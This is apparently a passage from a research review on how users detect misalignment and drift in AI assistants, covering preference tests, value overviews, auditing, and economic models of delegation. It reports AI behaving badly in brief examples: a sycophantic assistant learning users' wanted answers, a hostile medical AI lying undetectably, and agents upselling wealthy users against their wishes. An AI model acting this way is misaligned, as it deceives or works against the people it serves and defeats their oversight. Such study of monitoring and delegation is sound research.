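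Researchers tried such tests in a driving simulation, where the tester compared pairs of routes. With a simulated person, the best tests correctly classified every agent as acceptable or unacceptable, and one needed only six of the original 100 questions. With real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Dropping questions about closely matched routes raised accuracy at first, because fewer acceptable agents failed, but later lowered it, because more unacceptable agents passed.

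This was only a pilot. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and decided whether an agent was really aligned by whether one of its routes seemed reasonable to them. They say this procedure is justified only as a stand-in, and they left a full user study to later work.

### Repeating a test after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. But once a user has recorded her own answers, she can repeat the test with little effort, since software can give the same cases to the new version and count how often its answers differ from hers.

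Suppose an assistant makes the same choice its user would in 95% of cases, and an update lowers this to 80%. The user has recorded her own decisions on 20 typical cases, and she treats it as an alarm if the assistant differs from her on three or more. If the cases are independent, she has a 79% chance of catching the change, and about an 8% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To get the same evidence from ordinary use, she would have to read 20 of the assistant's decisions and make up her own mind about each.

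The arithmetic works less well for a narrow change. If the update makes the assistant harsher only towards students in an emergency, and one of the 20 cases is an emergency, the total will barely change. The user would have to check that case separately or include several like it. A sycophantic assistant could also pick up the answers she wants from earlier conversations, so she should run the test both in the assistant's normal setting and without access to those conversations.

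### Reading a system's objective

If developers could write down what a system is trying to achieve, users might not need a test. Most experiments on whether people understand such descriptions predate 2025 and involve robots or game-playing agents with simple objectives.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an early experiment in which 124 people tried to understand an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward it predicted, some saw both, and some got no explanation. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who got no explanation.

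In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared ways of explaining a reward function. They report that stating the reward directly worked well however complex it was, but that people understood less and had to work harder as the number of features grew. For complex rewards, summarising the features more abstractly reduced the workload and helped more than the other indirect methods. Stating the reward directly was the most successful method, but developers can't easily do this for a chatbot because an LLM has no short list of feature weights to print.

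Sanneman and Shah also found that alignment between a person's goals and an agent's reward function has two components, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment (as reported by McKinlay and colleagues). Roughly, feature alignment means that the agent cares about the right things in the right proportions, and policy alignment means that it acts as the person would. An assistant with *c* = 9 and *r* = 5 weighs care more heavily than the supervisor does, yet it makes the same choice as her on all four requests. A user might reject this assistant after reading its weights but would find nothing wrong with its decisions.

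People do badly when the description takes the form of rules. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people the rules governing a robot team in a game of capture the flag. For each of 30 sets of rules, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed a losing plan or ruled out every plan. They earned money for correct answers but got only 45% right. The correct answer was yes for half of the sets in the experiment, so someone who always answered yes would have scored about 50%.

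Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid sets and wrong about sets that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Someone reading a description of an assistant's values could make the same mistake by thinking of a case where the rules produce a good decision, without looking for a case where they permit a bad one.

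Translating the rules into English did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred English to formulas. The 13 participants familiar with this kind of logic scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such rules were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

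Training may not solve the problem. A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who had it with feedback.

A more recent experiment with specialists is more encouraging. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), people who build AI agents received a score for how well a reward function matched someone's preferences. Of these participants, 91% said the score, with or without a visualisation, improved their understanding and reduced mental demand. A common complaint was that the score alone was not enough, and 73% preferred to have the visualisation too. But three participants chose perfectly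 with neither aid, and faster than when they had both. The percentages suggest a sample of about 11, so this is weak evidence even about specialists.

### Showing writers an AI's values

A developer can also give users a rough picture of what a system favours. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* with 149 people, 73 in India and 76 in the United States. Each person wrote two short texts, one about a favourite food or festival and the other either describing a favourite celebrity or asking a boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time.

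To make the overview, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4o at least ten times each and showed its typical answers as bar charts. Family and work were "very important", for instance, and politics was "not important at all". One group saw this overview before writing. Another answered the same questions first and then saw it, and a third saw GPT-4o's answers next to their own. Reliance here means the share of the final text that came from the AI:

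| Group | People | Reliance | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overview | 40 | 36.4% | 0.53 |
| Overview only | 39 | 23.8% | 0.46 |
| Own survey, then overview | 34 | 29.7% | 0.58 |
| Own survey, then comparison | 36 | 32.2% | 0.60 |

Reliance on the AI was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw an overview of its values than in the group that saw none. The difference was significant only for the group that saw the overview alone, where reliance was about a third lower. Reliance in that group was lower among both Indian and American participants. Compared with texts written with no overview, texts on the same topic were also less alike in that group but more alike in the other two overview groups.

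Adding a comparison with the user's own values therefore didn't help, contrary to what Gao and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person and so increased trust in it, or that users found the charts too crude to represent their values. The experiment didn't test either explanation. The comparison may not have done any harm either, since a gap at least as large as that between 23.8% and 32.2% would arise by chance about one time in seven if it had no effect.

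Even the main result is uncertain. Reliance did not differ significantly in an overall test of the four groups. The researchers also treated each person's two texts as independent, and if people relied on the AI equally in both, the one significant difference would no longer meet their significance threshold.

Another problem is that people with no overview answered the values survey before they wrote, while the overview-only group answered it afterwards. The survey's fifteen questions about family, work and God might have tired people or changed how they wrote. The group that answered the survey and then saw the plain overview is a cleaner comparison. Its reliance was 18% lower than that of the group with no overview, but that difference could easily be chance.

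### Better discrimination or general caution

Lower reliance doesn't show that people got better at spotting suggestions that conflicted with their values. Suppose a writer sees 100 suggestions, of which 80 fit her values and 20 don't. She accepts half of each kind at first. These invented figures show two ways in which an overview could cut her total by 20%:

| | Fitting suggestions accepted | Conflicting suggestions accepted | Total |
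|---|---|---|---|
| No overview | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| General caution | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Better discrimination | 38 | 2 | 40 |

If the user becomes more cautious about all suggestions, she gives up eight useful ones to avoid two bad ones, and a fifth of those she accepts still conflict with her values. If she instead gets better at telling which suggestions conflict with her values, that share falls to a twentieth. Gao and colleagues' measure of reliance would hardly distinguish these two cases.

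Their experiment gave people little chance to accept or reject suggestions based on values anyway. The researchers had GPT-4o classify all 21,557 suggestions against the values in the overview, and most were neutral. Some supported the importance of family, friends or leisure, but very few contradicted anything in the overview. Someone who disagreed with GPT-4o about politics or God would seldom have seen a suggestion to reject for that reason.

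One result hints that an overview of the AI's values helped people respond to differences from their own. Among people who saw an overview, those whose answers differed more from GPT-4o's relied on the AI less, mainly when they differed on social values. But the researchers didn't run this analysis on people who saw no overview, and writers with unusual values might reject more suggestions whether or not anyone tells them what the AI favours. Nationality could also explain some of the pattern, because Americans relied on the AI much less than Indians did and the analysis did not adjust for country.

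Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the overview may not have reflected GPT-4o's actual values. A simple check would be to show some people the real answers and others a shuffled set. If both sets reduce reliance equally, the overview only makes people more cautious. If people who see the real answers reject more of the suggestions that conflict with their own values, without rejecting more of the rest, the overview helps them tell the two kinds apart.

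General caution can still be useful. Someone writing about a family festival may want more of the words to be her own, even if every suggestion is harmless. Gao and colleagues' overview also appears to have had more effect than the general warnings that failed to protect people from a slanted autocomplete. But the experiments with those warnings measured changes in opinion, not how much text people accepted.

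### What each aid needs from the user

| Aid | Knowledge of one's own values | Effort | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test built from the user's choices | Consistent choices in particular cases | High at first, then low | Run the same cases again |
| Description of the system's objective or rules | Enough to recognise a decision she would reject | High, since she has to think of exceptions | Read the changes |
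| Overview of the system's values | None to read it, but some to act on it | Low | Read a new overview |
| Overview with a comparison | Answers to a values survey | Moderate | Read a new comparison |

An overview is the easiest of these to use, but the supervisor would have learned little from a chart in which work and family were both "very important". She needed to know what the assistant would do when a rule conflicted with a student's emergency. A test can include that conflict, and she can answer it even if she can't state her values in general terms, but she has to think of the conflict beforehand.

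A developer can update an overview of a system's values without involving users, as long as someone measures the new version's values. A personal test doesn't depend on anyone else's measurements, but it goes out of date when the user's own values change. She can check by answering the old questions again without looking at her earlier answers or the assistant's. If her answers have stayed the same and the assistant's have changed, the assistant has drifted.

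## How missed misalignment changes models of delegation

A user who has never tested her assistant still has to decide what to delegate to it. Economists and philosophers have modelled this decision, usually assuming that the user knows how far the assistant's preferences differ from hers, or at least has reasonable beliefs about it. Experiments on predicting an AI's choices suggest that many users don't, and a few recent models show how much worse off this leaves them. Nearly all of these models treat the mismatch as fixed, so the extension to drift below is only an illustration with invented numbers.

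### Better information against different preferences

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the usual reasons for delegating: the agent may be more capable, know more or have more time. To benefit from these advantages, the principal has to give the agent some discretion, and that discretion allows a difference in their preferences to harm the principal.

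Jensen and Meckling analysed these costs in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their analysis to AI. The principal spends resources on monitoring, and the agent accepts limits on what it can do, which also has a cost. Some loss remains because the agent still makes different choices than the principal would. If the thesis supervisor lets her assistant send emails without approval, she saves reading time but the remaining loss grows.

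*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) states the trade-off exactly for yes-or-no decisions. Xu's agent is a human, such as a social worker who knows things that an algorithm does not, but the reasoning also fits an AI agent. Suppose the principal is a supervisor who grants an extension if an emergency is at least 40% likely to be genuine, and the agent is an assistant who requires 60%. Xu calls the range between the two cut-offs the disagreement interval. Delegation makes the principal strictly better off only if the agent's private information can move the probability both below and above the whole interval.

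Suppose the student's email alone makes the emergency 70% likely, so the supervisor and the assistant would both grant the extension. The assistant can also check university records. If the records move the probability to either 20% or 90%, the supervisor would agree with the assistant's decision either way, so she benefits from the check. If the records are less informative and move it to either 50% or 90%, the assistant refuses at 50%, where she would have granted the extension, so she would be better off if it had never checked. A better-informed agent can therefore be worse for the principal, whereas Xu finds that a better-aligned agent never is.

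Xu assumes the principal knows both cut-offs. If the supervisor thought the assistant's cut-off was 45%, she would expect it to grant the extension at 50% and would see no harm in delegating.

### How aligned an agent has to be

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop the assumption that the principal knows what the agent is like. She can only assign probabilities to its characteristics, and she weighs its alignment (how closely its objectives match hers), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which decisions and options it has access to).

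They first ask when she should be willing to delegate every possible decision. If the agent shares her values, she has to trust its beliefs completely, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some payoff to be at least *t*, she must expect at least *t* too. If its values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whatever combination of beliefs and values the agent might have, learning it must leave her agreeing with the agent's preferences between any two actions.

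The proof shows why a single disagreement breaks this condition. Suppose that, for one possible combination, she would prefer to grant a request and the agent would prefer to refuse it. We can then construct a decision whose two options differ only if the agent has that combination. She expects to lose by delegating this decision, so she can't be willing to delegate every decision.

This is a sound argument against handing over every decision, but the standard is very demanding because it includes decisions designed to exploit the one disagreement between supervisor and assistant, and nobody faces all of those. The supervisor could let an assistant that ranks rules above compassion reserve rooms and order books for years without any loss.

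Herrmann and colleagues therefore also ask when to delegate a particular class of decisions, where delegation only has to benefit the person delegating on average. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 points on average. Bob could decide for her after learning one value that is not in the box. But he values opening boxes either 4 points more or 3 points less than she does, with equal probability.

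Some of the paper's sums contain minor errors, but Alice's average payoff can be calculated from the set-up. Delegating to Bob would give her 2.33 if he shared her preferences, but it gives her only 1.92 because he doesn't. His information adds 0.33 to her payoff and his misalignment subtracts 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

This conclusion can reverse when the agent has access to more options. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes worth an average of 0.67 to her, while Bob has access to five worth an average of 1.9 to her. Even if Bob charged one point per decision, she would do better by delegating. A further example is meant to show that a misaligned agent can be worth his fee, but it fails because Bob's choices gain Alice about $23 per box and he charges $50.

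The framework works out a principal's best choice from her beliefs, so false beliefs can lead her to choose badly. If Alice wrongly thinks that Bob shares her preferences, she correctly calculates from that belief that delegating is worth 2.33, delegates, and ends up with 1.92 instead of 2.

### A user who misjudges the AI

He and his colleagues build this sort of mistake into a model of delegation. In their example, someone decides how much to give to a charity without knowing how effective it is, but the model also fits the thesis supervisor if she has to decide how long an extension should be.

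The right extension for an average supervisor, *ω*, varies from case to case. Measured relative to the usual length, it is normally distributed with mean zero and variance *σ*². This supervisor's type, *θ*, is how much more she wants to give than the average supervisor would. Her ideal extension is therefore *ω* + *θ*, and her loss is the squared difference between the actual extension and this ideal. The AI chooses *ω* + *b* for every supervisor, regardless of *θ*, where *b* is its bias relative to the average supervisor.

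She doesn't know *ω* unless she reads the case, which has an attention cost of *c*. She can avoid this cost by giving every student the same extension or by delegating. If she delegates, she expects the AI to choose

*ω* + *rb* + *ρθ*.

Here *r* is the share of the AI's bias that she foresees, and *ρ* is how far she projects her own type onto it. Someone with accurate beliefs has *r* = 1 and *ρ* = 0. These are the average losses, assuming for now that reading a case tells her exactly what it needs:

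| Option | Loss she expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same extension | *σ*² | *σ*² |
| Read the case and decide | *c* | *c* |
| Delegate | average of (*rb* − (1 − *ρ*)*θ*)² | average of (*b* − *θ*)² |

The last row comes from subtracting her ideal choice from the AI's, which removes *ω*. Multiplying out the square that she expects gives

*r*²E[*b*²] + (1 − *ρ*)²*θ*² − 2*r*(1 − *ρ*)*θ*E[*b*],

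where E stands for the average over cases. He and colleagues assume in their first proposition that the AI's bias averages out to zero, so the last term disappears. The user then delegates if and only if

*r*²E[*b*²] + (1 − *ρ*)²*θ*² < min{*σ*², *c*}.

If she still has only a rough idea of what the case needs after reading it, her remaining error adds to *c*. This makes delegation look more attractive, and it may well be.

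Both misperceptions shrink the left-hand side of this condition and so increase delegation. Squaring makes the effect larger than it may seem. With *r* = 0.15 and *ρ* = 0.4, which are typical of what He and colleagues measured, the user foresees only about 2% of the loss from the AI's bias and 36% of the loss from her own unusual preferences.

### Three ways to lose by delegating

In the cases below, the variance *σ*² is 1, so giving everyone the same extension always results in a loss of 1. When *θ* is zero, the term containing E[*b*] disappears, so the AI's bias can be the same in every case.

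| Case | *b* | *θ* | *r* | *ρ* | Cost of reading | Loss she expects from delegating | Actual loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased AI | 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 | any | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.25 |
| AI before an improvement | 2.1 | 0 | 0.5 | any | 0.95 | 1.10 | 4.41 |
| AI after the improvement | 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 | any | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Unusual user | 0 | 1.2 | any | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.44 |

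The user delegates to the biased AI because she expects to lose 0.05, but she actually loses 2.25. She would have lost 0.5 by reading the case and only 1 by giving everyone the same extension. The second proposition in He and colleagues' paper covers users like her, who have average preferences. If the AI's bias is large enough that E[*b*²] exceeds *σ*², none of these users would delegate to it if their beliefs were accurate, but one who foresees less than a fraction *σ*/√E[*b*²] of the bias sometimes will. In this example, that fraction is two-thirds.

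The problem remains when the bias is smaller. If *b* is 0.8, delegating leads to a loss of 0.64, so it makes sense only when the effort of reading the case would exceed that. But a user with *r* = 0.15 delegates as soon as the effort exceeds about 0.01.

The two middle rows show how a better AI can leave its user worse off. When the bias is 2.1, she expects to lose 1.10 by delegating, so she reads the case herself and loses 0.95. When the bias falls to 1.9, she expects to lose only 0.90 by delegating, so she delegates and actually loses 3.61. The smaller bias would have helped a user who already delegated, but it harms this one because it leads her to start delegating.

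This result probably matters less than plain over-delegation, because it affects only users who are close to switching to delegation. She switches when *b* falls below √*c*/*r*. With *r* = 0.15 and the same cost of reading, she switches at a bias of 6.5, so she would already be delegating to almost any AI good enough to sell, and improvements would help her. The danger is more realistic for decisions that need little attention. If the cost of reading a case is only 0.05, she switches at a bias of about 1.5, and her loss rises from 0.05 to more than 2.

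In the last row, the AI suits the average supervisor perfectly, but this supervisor wants to give much more time than average. She expects to lose 0.52 by delegating but loses 1.44, more than the 0.8 she would have lost by reading the case. The third proposition generalises this. Users whose *θ* is between *σ* and *σ*/(1 − *ρ*) from the average, in either direction, should never delegate to such an AI but sometimes do, and those closer to the average delegate too often.

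Users with still more unusual preferences are safe, because they can see despite self-projection that the AI won't suit them. The fourth proposition is therefore that, with self-projection, users with more unusual preferences can do better than those closer to the average. This never happens among users with accurate beliefs, because the AI suits those with more unusual preferences less. Suppose reading costs 0.95 and *ρ* is 0.4. A user with *θ* = 1.6 expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, so she delegates and actually loses 2.56. A user with *θ* = 1.7 expects to lose 1.04, so she reads the case and loses only 0.95.

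Under the same formula, projection can also cause too little delegation, which He and colleagues rule out by assuming that the AI's bias averages zero or that the user has average preferences. Suppose the AI and the user both always give 1.2 more than the average supervisor would. She would lose nothing by delegating. But with *r* = 0.15 and *ρ* = 0.4, she expects to lose 0.29, so if the effort of reading a case is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, she reads every case for no benefit. In the experiment, participants who gave away half their tokens made a similar mistake about GPT-4o.

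### When the system changes after the user delegates

In these models, the AI stays the same after the user delegates to it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that learning can change an AI agent's memory, skills and behaviour after someone has given it authority.

Suppose the supervisor has average preferences and delegates extensions to an assistant with no bias, which saves her 0.5 on each decision. An update then gives it a bias of 1.5. Each decision now costs her 2.25, which is 1.75 more than deciding for herself. She reads a random share *q* of its decisions, and when she reads a biased one, she recognises the problem with probability *H*. It takes 1/(*qH*) decisions on average for her to notice, so her expected extra loss is

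1.75/(*qH*).

With a hit rate of 60%, she notices after about 17 decisions, with a loss of 29, if she reads one decision in ten. If she reads one in fifty, she notices after about 83, with a loss of 146, which cancels out the attention she saved on the previous 292 decisions.

Drift that affects only some requests takes longer to notice. If the update changes the assistant's behaviour only towards students in an emergency, and they send one request in twenty, she needs twenty times as long to notice as she would if it affected every request. But if she reads one decision in ten, about 17 students get the wrong extension before she notices in either case. The main difference for her is the number of false alarms. If she wrongly objects to 10% of the sound decisions she reads, she raises about three false alarms before she catches a real problem, compared with none if every decision is biased.

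If drift is gradual and the bias grows by the same amount with each decision, the loss per decision grows with the square of the time since the drift began. The early errors are the hardest to spot, but they cause the least loss. The total loss grows roughly with the cube of that time, so a user who takes 40 decisions to notice instead of 20 loses nearly eight times as much.

All this assumes that her own preferences don't change. If working with the assistant moves her *θ* from 0 to 1, her loss per decision is still 2.25 by her original standard but only 0.25 by her new one, so she may see little reason to object.

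### What a check is worth

Whether a user should check for drift depends on more than the hit rate. Let *p* be the probability that the system has drifted, *D* the loss she avoids by finding out now, *F* the false alarm rate, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *k* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

*pHD* > (1 − *p*)*FA* + *k*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has drifted as above, and the next opportunity to check is 100 decisions away, so *D* is 175. After a false alarm, the supervisor handles 20 requests herself before trusting the assistant again, a loss of 10. A test with a 79% hit rate and an 8% false alarm rate, like the earlier example with 20 recorded cases, is then worth about 6.2 before subtracting the effort of running it. Repeating a recorded test takes almost no effort, so she should do it. Reading 20 new decisions instead would take effort valued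 at 10, which is more than the test is worth.

Being more suspicious may not help. If it raised her hit rate to 90% but her false alarm rate to 30%, the check would be worth only about 5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a measured example in which the reviewers were AI models, not people. Showing them a detailed record of how another AI had done its work eliminated 7 missed errors per 1,000 items but added 105 false alarms. The record was worth showing only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

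The effort of checking an AI's work is a particular problem for questions of value. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even if someone reviews all its output, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when an AI copies figures from a form. Where the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. To tell whether an AI assistant gave a student the right extension, a supervisor has to read almost everything she would have read to decide for herself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that for high-stakes tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI may make it cheaper to delegate to a human.

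Users can check fewer decisions by choosing which ones to audit. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) use a confidence score for each AI decision to choose which ones to send to an expert. Their method minimises the number of checks while keeping the share of AI errors that nobody audits below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score means more checks. But the guarantee covers only whether an expert looks at an error, so a supervisor who recognises 60% of the bad decisions she reads will still let the other 40% through.

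The hit rate also affects how many checks a user needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an organisation's staff still understand its AI-assisted research. It calculates that if a quarter of audits would fail and auditors recognise every failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If auditors recognise only 60% of failures, they need 29 audits, and if only one audit in twenty would fail, they need 152 at that same recognition rate. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds a similar pattern when auditors test whether an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If they want twice the precision when errors are half as common, they need at least four times as many cases.

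The misperception that leads a user to delegate too readily may also leave her with no reason to check for drift. With *r* = 0.15, the supervisor thinks a bias of 1.5 would lose her only 0.05 per decision, and delegating saves her 0.5. She would therefore expect to keep delegating even if she knew the assistant had drifted that far, so she sees no value in checking.

### How much depends on the assumptions

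Squaring the errors gives large ones much more weight. If the loss were the size of the error instead, the user with the biased AI would expect to lose 0.23 and actually lose 1.5, while reading the case would still mean a loss of 0.5. She would make the same mistake, but it would add 1 to her loss instead of 1.75. The unusual user would also still delegate wrongly. In the improvement example, giving everyone the same extension would now mean a loss of only 0.8, so the user would not delegate until the bias fell below 1.6. The main conclusions therefore hold, though the numbers change. Neither way of measuring loss fits decisions where a small error does no harm and a large one is a disaster.

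In He and colleagues' model, the user must also delegate completely or not at all. In practice, many assistants draft something for the user to approve. This is safer only if the user actually considers the alternatives. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction between formal and real authority to argue that a system that chooses the options and how to present them can gain real authority even if a manager still signs off.

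Another possibility is to limit what the AI can influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who can't tell whether a medical AI is fully aligned or fully hostile. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer gives the AI a fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and treating only that group gives an average value of 0.4 per patient.

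A hostile AI can instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. She treats the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6. If these are the only two outcomes, consulting the AI is worthwhile only if she is more than 60% sure it is aligned.

If the supervisor is less sure that the AI is aligned, Fudenberg and Liang's solution is to give it only facts that pick out small groups. In a population where a quarter of patients need treatment, an AI that knows only whether a patient belongs to a particular 1% can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. Similarly, the supervisor could let her AI assistant decide one rare type of request and handle the rest herself. This limits the damage even if nobody notices the misalignment. However, how much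 to reveal still depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be aligned, and she will reveal too much if she is overconfident.

The AI in He and colleagues' model also treats everyone alike and can't take instructions. Letting users say what they want should reduce the loss from unusual preferences, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence that people differ considerably in how well they can state their preferences, and that this affects the results they get from AI agents. An agent that knows its user can also work against her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as an agent recommending more expensive options to users it infers are wealthy, even if they ask it not to. In the model's terms, *b* would then depend on the user, and a wealthy user who compared recommendations with other wealthy users would see nothing unusual.

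### Learning and competition

The most important omission from He and colleagues' model is probably learning, since the user decides once and never sees the result. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which a principal repeatedly chooses whether to delegate, observes her payoff each time and learns which option is better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm tended to settle on the right choice. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Trial and error also depends on feedback that users of real assistants often lack.

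This kind of learning is slow to detect drift because the algorithm averages all past results, so a long good record hides a recent change. After 300 decisions with no loss, the supervisor's assistant would have to make about 86 decisions at a loss of 2.25 each before its average loss exceeded the 0.5 she would lose by reading each case. Giving more weight to recent results would speed this up but cause more false alarms.

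*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an agent whose objective and abilities can change over time. The designer can use what it learns from monitoring the agent to set the agent's later permissions, and the prospect of losing permissions can discipline the agent. The analysis supports giving an AI autonomy in stages. But the designer needs to know how the agent might change, and the disciplining effect works only if the agent responds to future permissions, which an email assistant may not do. Stages could still limit the damage such an assistant does and give its supervisor time to learn, but they would not make it behave better. The model is better suited to a company that controls its agents' permissions than to a single user who clicks "allow".

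Missed misalignment could also weaken the protection users get from competition between AI systems, because they have less reason to leave a system if they underestimate how badly it serves them. A user with average preferences and *r* = 0.15 would expect to lose 0.05 with an AI whose bias is 1.5 and 0.01 with one whose bias is 0.5. Her actual losses would be 2.25 and 0.25. The better system is worth 2 more to her per decision, but she thinks the difference is less than 0.05, so a slightly lower price or a friendlier manner could lead her to choose the worse one.

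A user also cannot assume that different systems depart from her values in the same way. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, had five AI models choose working hours and income for a person, in 4,500 runs that varied the instructions and the person's circumstances. When told to follow the person's interests, as measured by a score, the models chose the best option every time. When given a conflicting objective, Claude mostly kept to the best option, GLM mostly chose less work and income, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen erred in both directions.

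Zhang and colleagues mainly study what a government can learn from people's incomes. They show that the same income figures can come from people whose AI has them working too much and from people whose AI has them working too little, so a government cannot tell from the figures alone whether more work would help or harm them. A user who judges her assistant only by results has a similar problem, because two assistants can produce the same monthly income for her even if one of them ignores how tired she is.
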